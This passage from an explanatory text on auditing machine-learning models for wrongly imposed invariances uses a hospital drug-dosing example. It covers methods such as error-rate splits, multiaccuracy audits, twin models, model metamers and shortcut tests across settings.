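| All | 400 | 24 | 6% |

If the 24 errors had nothing to do with kidney function, about 5 of them would be expected among the 80 patients with poor kidneys. The chance that all 24 would fall in that group is far below one in a billion. The hospital can make this comparison only if it kept the kidney entries, so it should log a feature even when the model isn't allowed to use it.

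Real logs contain errors. If 5% of the outcomes in the log were wrong at random, the model would appear to be wrong for about 26 of the 80 patients with poor kidneys (32%) and 16 of the other 320 (5%). The difference is still obvious, and a log of around a hundred cases would usually be enough to detect it.

The effect is much harder to detect if kidney function decides the dose in only 1% of cases instead of 30%. The apparent error rates would be 5.9% for patients with poor kidney function and 5.0% for the others. In a log of 400 cases, that difference is less than one extra error. The hospital would need roughly 30,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

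It would need far fewer if someone could guess where to look. Among patients who need the drug that the kidneys clear, the model would appear wrong for 95% of those with poor kidneys and 5% of the others. A log of 1,500 cases would contain on average three such patients with poor kidneys, and random mistakes in the log would make all three look like errors only once in 8,000 times. A pharmacist's suspicion about one drug could therefore be worth more than tens of thousands of additional records. (An auditor who searches thousands of small groups for a bad one will find some by chance, and should confirm any discovery on fresh cases.)

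An auditor may not know which feature to split by. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, train a simple model to predict another model's errors from a small labelled set. Let $f(x)$ be the audited model's output, $y(x)$ the right answer (0 or 1), and $c(x)$ any function from a chosen collection, such as one that is 1 for patients over 80 and 0 for everyone else. The model passes if, for every $c$ in the collection,

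$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x) - y(x))\big] \le \alpha .$$

The tolerance $\alpha$ has to be small if the affected group is small. If $c$ marks patients with poor kidneys, the average in the 400-case log is $24/400 = 0.06$, so the model would pass with a tolerance of 0.1 even though it is wrong for 30% of these patients.

Kim and colleagues audited a network that classified faces as male or female. It misclassified 5.4% of faces overall, but 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. The audit did not use anyone's recorded sex or race. On a second set of photographs, the faces it scored as most likely to be misclassified were those of women in general. After one round of correction, they were those of dark-skinned women. Someone looking at those faces could have guessed which features to examine.

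The audit worked somewhat better when it described the faces with a separate network trained to preserve as much of each image as possible. Correcting the errors it found left an overall error of 4.1%, compared with 4.5% and 4.9% when the audit used the classifier's own internal layers. The differences are modest but in the expected direction, because a model trained to ignore a feature may have removed it from those layers, and an audit that uses them could then miss it.

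The network's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of audit. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) deliberately imposed invariances that were too broad and found that confidence still matched average accuracy well, although labels revealed the mistake. Some models also estimate separately how much of their uncertainty comes from noise in the data and how much from their own limitations. Berman and colleagues show that a wrong invariance can cause such a model to attribute errors to noise. A developer who trusted that estimate would think the 24 errors were unavoidable.

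A gap in error rates can have causes other than an invariance. The network in the face experiment, for example, had seen fewer photographs of some groups, and nobody had trained it to ignore sex. To find out whether an invariance caused the gap, the auditor needs to compare the model with one that lacks the invariance.

### Training a twin

One way is to compare the model with a *twin*, which has the same design and training data but may use the ignored feature. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) formalizes this comparison as a test that fits one model with an invariance and one without, then checks whether the invariance reduces error on held-out data. The paper proves that the test can recover the correct set of invariances when the candidates form a finite group, such as the quarter turns of an image.

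Only the cases where the two models disagree are worth studying, because a label cannot show which model is better when both give the same answer. Of the 400 prescriptions, a twin that had learned the kidney rule would disagree with the original on 24, and a pharmacist could review those instead of all 400.

Two models with the same training set-up will also sometimes disagree by chance, so the auditor should train several of each kind and look for disagreements that persist. Finding none is only weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter, because if it matters in just 1% of cases, the twin may not have learned to use it.

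### Asking people about inputs that the model treats alike

All the checks so far start from cases someone has already collected. An auditor can also generate inputs that a model treats as the same and ask people whether they are. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues did this for models of vision and hearing in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They started with random noise and adjusted it until the activations at a chosen stage of a model nearly matched those for a natural image or sound. They kept the result, called a *model metamer*, only if the model also gave it the same label as the original.

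People then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision models, they recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and for the last stages they did little better than guessing. Many of those metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for two speech models, where people had to identify a spoken word. Changes to training or design made metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images or sounds.

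Unlike tests of a named feature, this method can reveal an invariance that nobody suspected. However, pictures that look like noise seldom turn up in use, so an unrecognisable metamer doesn't show that the model makes mistakes on ordinary images. Feather and colleagues also found that when people couldn't recognise a model's metamers, other models often couldn't either. Much of the mismatch between models and people therefore seems to come from quirks of each model rather than from anything an overseer decided.

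A more targeted version starts with a natural input and changes only the suspected feature. Researchers did this by altering digits by hand. *MAME*, a method from 2026, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers. Both approaches require people to judge the right answer by looking, which they can do for a digit but not for the brightness of tissue in a microscope image or the safe dose of a drug.

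If an overseer can think of cases where the feature *should* change the answer, the easiest check is to add them to the ordinary tests. The tests with correct hints and the questions about real differences between groups are examples of such cases. A model that never responds to the feature will fail them, however well it does on the usual invariance tests. The cases have to come from someone who doubts the original judgment or at least knows its exceptions.

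### A real feature or a shortcut?

If the twin does better than the original model on held-out data, it may be using something that matters, or it may have found a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites a study in which the model of scanner strongly predicted whether an image had a hip fracture label. A twin allowed to detect the scanner would probably do better on new images from the same hospital, even though the scanner has no effect on whether a bone is broken.

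Lawrence and colleagues' experiments show that familiar data can be misleading. The table gives the accuracy of models trained with and without random rotation, both on the usual test items and on randomly rotated ones that kept their original labels.

| Data | Training | Usual test items | Randomly turned items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D objects | No turning | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| 3D objects | Random turning | 62.0% | 62.4% |
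| Handwritten digits | No turning | 98.8% | 40.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Random turning | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On the usual 3D objects, the model that could use orientation was 16 points ahead of the one that could not. Turning the objects broke the link between orientation and category without changing any right answer, since a chair on its side is still a chair. The model that relied on orientation then fell 45 points behind, because it had learned how the makers of the collection line up their objects. An overseer who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that orientation mattered.

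The results for digits show the same pattern, but orientation matters for digits, and the test kept the original label even for an upside-down 6. Unless someone independently works out the right answer for the edited version, editing a feature can't show whether it is a shortcut or really matters.

Nobody can edit a patient's kidneys, so the overseer has to find settings in which the suspected shortcut is absent. Suppose the hospital's software fills in the reduced dose for every patient with poor kidneys who needs the drug, and the doctors leave it there. The hospital's records would look the same whether the full dose is dangerous or the software is merely overcautious, and in both cases the twin would match 100% of the recorded doses and the original model 94%. At a second hospital without this software, where doctors choose the dose by watching how patients react, the two possibilities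 come apart:

| | Twin | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, either way | 100% | 94% |
| Second hospital, if the full dose is dangerous | 100% | 94% |
| Second hospital, if only the software was cautious | 94% | 100% |

The comparison works because only the suspected shortcut has changed. If the second hospital also used a version of the drug that needs no adjustment, the twin would do worse than the other model there, even though kidney function matters at the first hospital.

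The overseer also needs to know which records came from which setting. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a numerical example. A real feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time in each of two settings, while a spurious one disagrees 10% of the time in the first and 30% in the second. If the records are marked by setting, the overseer can see that only the real feature has a steady link to the label. If the overseer pools equal numbers of records from the two settings, both features disagree with the label 20% of the time, and their links to the label no longer distinguish them.

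Some methods try to infer the settings from the pooled data. The two that this paper examined failed and did worse than ordinary training. *ZIN* (2022) proves that under certain conditions no method can identify all the stable features without knowing the settings or having extra information about them. Even when the settings are known, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) says they have to differ in ways that expose every spurious feature. Ten hospitals with the same software, for example, would be no more useful than one.

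It is especially hard to judge features that are medically relevant but can also serve as shortcuts. Age affects the risk of many diseases, but a model could also use it as a crude substitute for looking at the scan. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* trains a series of models that retain more or less information about age, then measures whether the performance gaps between age groups change as well. If they do, the model was probably using age as a shortcut in a way that affects fairness. The researchers found that the amount of age information in a model was a poor guide to how much the model used it, so detecting that information is weak evidence that the model relies on age.

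*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut, so two overseers may reasonably disagree about the settings in which a link must hold.

### Choosing a check, and what no check can find

The right check depends mainly on what evidence the overseer has.

| Evidence available | What to do | What remains unknown |
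|---|---|---|
| Inputs without labels | Run the classifier test | Whether the feature affects the right answer |
| Independent labels, but no model yet | Compare similar cases that differ in the feature, or run the conditional randomisation test | Whether the link holds in other settings |
| A model and later outcomes, with the feature on record | Compare error rates by the value of the feature | Whether the invariance caused the gap |
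| The same, and the means to train another model | Train a twin and get labels for the disagreements | Whether the twin uses a real feature or a shortcut |
| A setting without the suspected shortcut | Compare the model and its twin there | Whether other shortcuts hold in both settings |
| People who can judge the right answer by looking | Have them label metamers or edited inputs | Features that people can't perceive or all misjudge |
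| Only labels that follow the overseer's rule | Get new labels or outcomes first | Whether the rule is right |

No amount of data or computing power can fix the problem in the last row. Suppose a pharmacist labels all 1,000 prescriptions under a rule to disregard kidney function, so that all 300 patients who need the drug get the full dose. The records would be identical whether or not that dose harms patients with poor kidneys, so a test that uses only those records must give the same result in both cases. Kidney function would not improve the predictions of a twin trained on them, and both models would score 100%.

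Later outcomes can show whether an ignored feature mattered, but they can mislead if earlier decisions affected them. For example, asthma seemed to lower the risk for pneumonia patients because those with asthma received extra care. The recorded outcomes were accurate, but they did not show what would have happened to these patients under ordinary care.

If the hospital never recorded kidney function, it could still notice from later outcomes that 6% of its patients had received the wrong dose. But if nothing else in the records distinguished those patients, the errors would look random.
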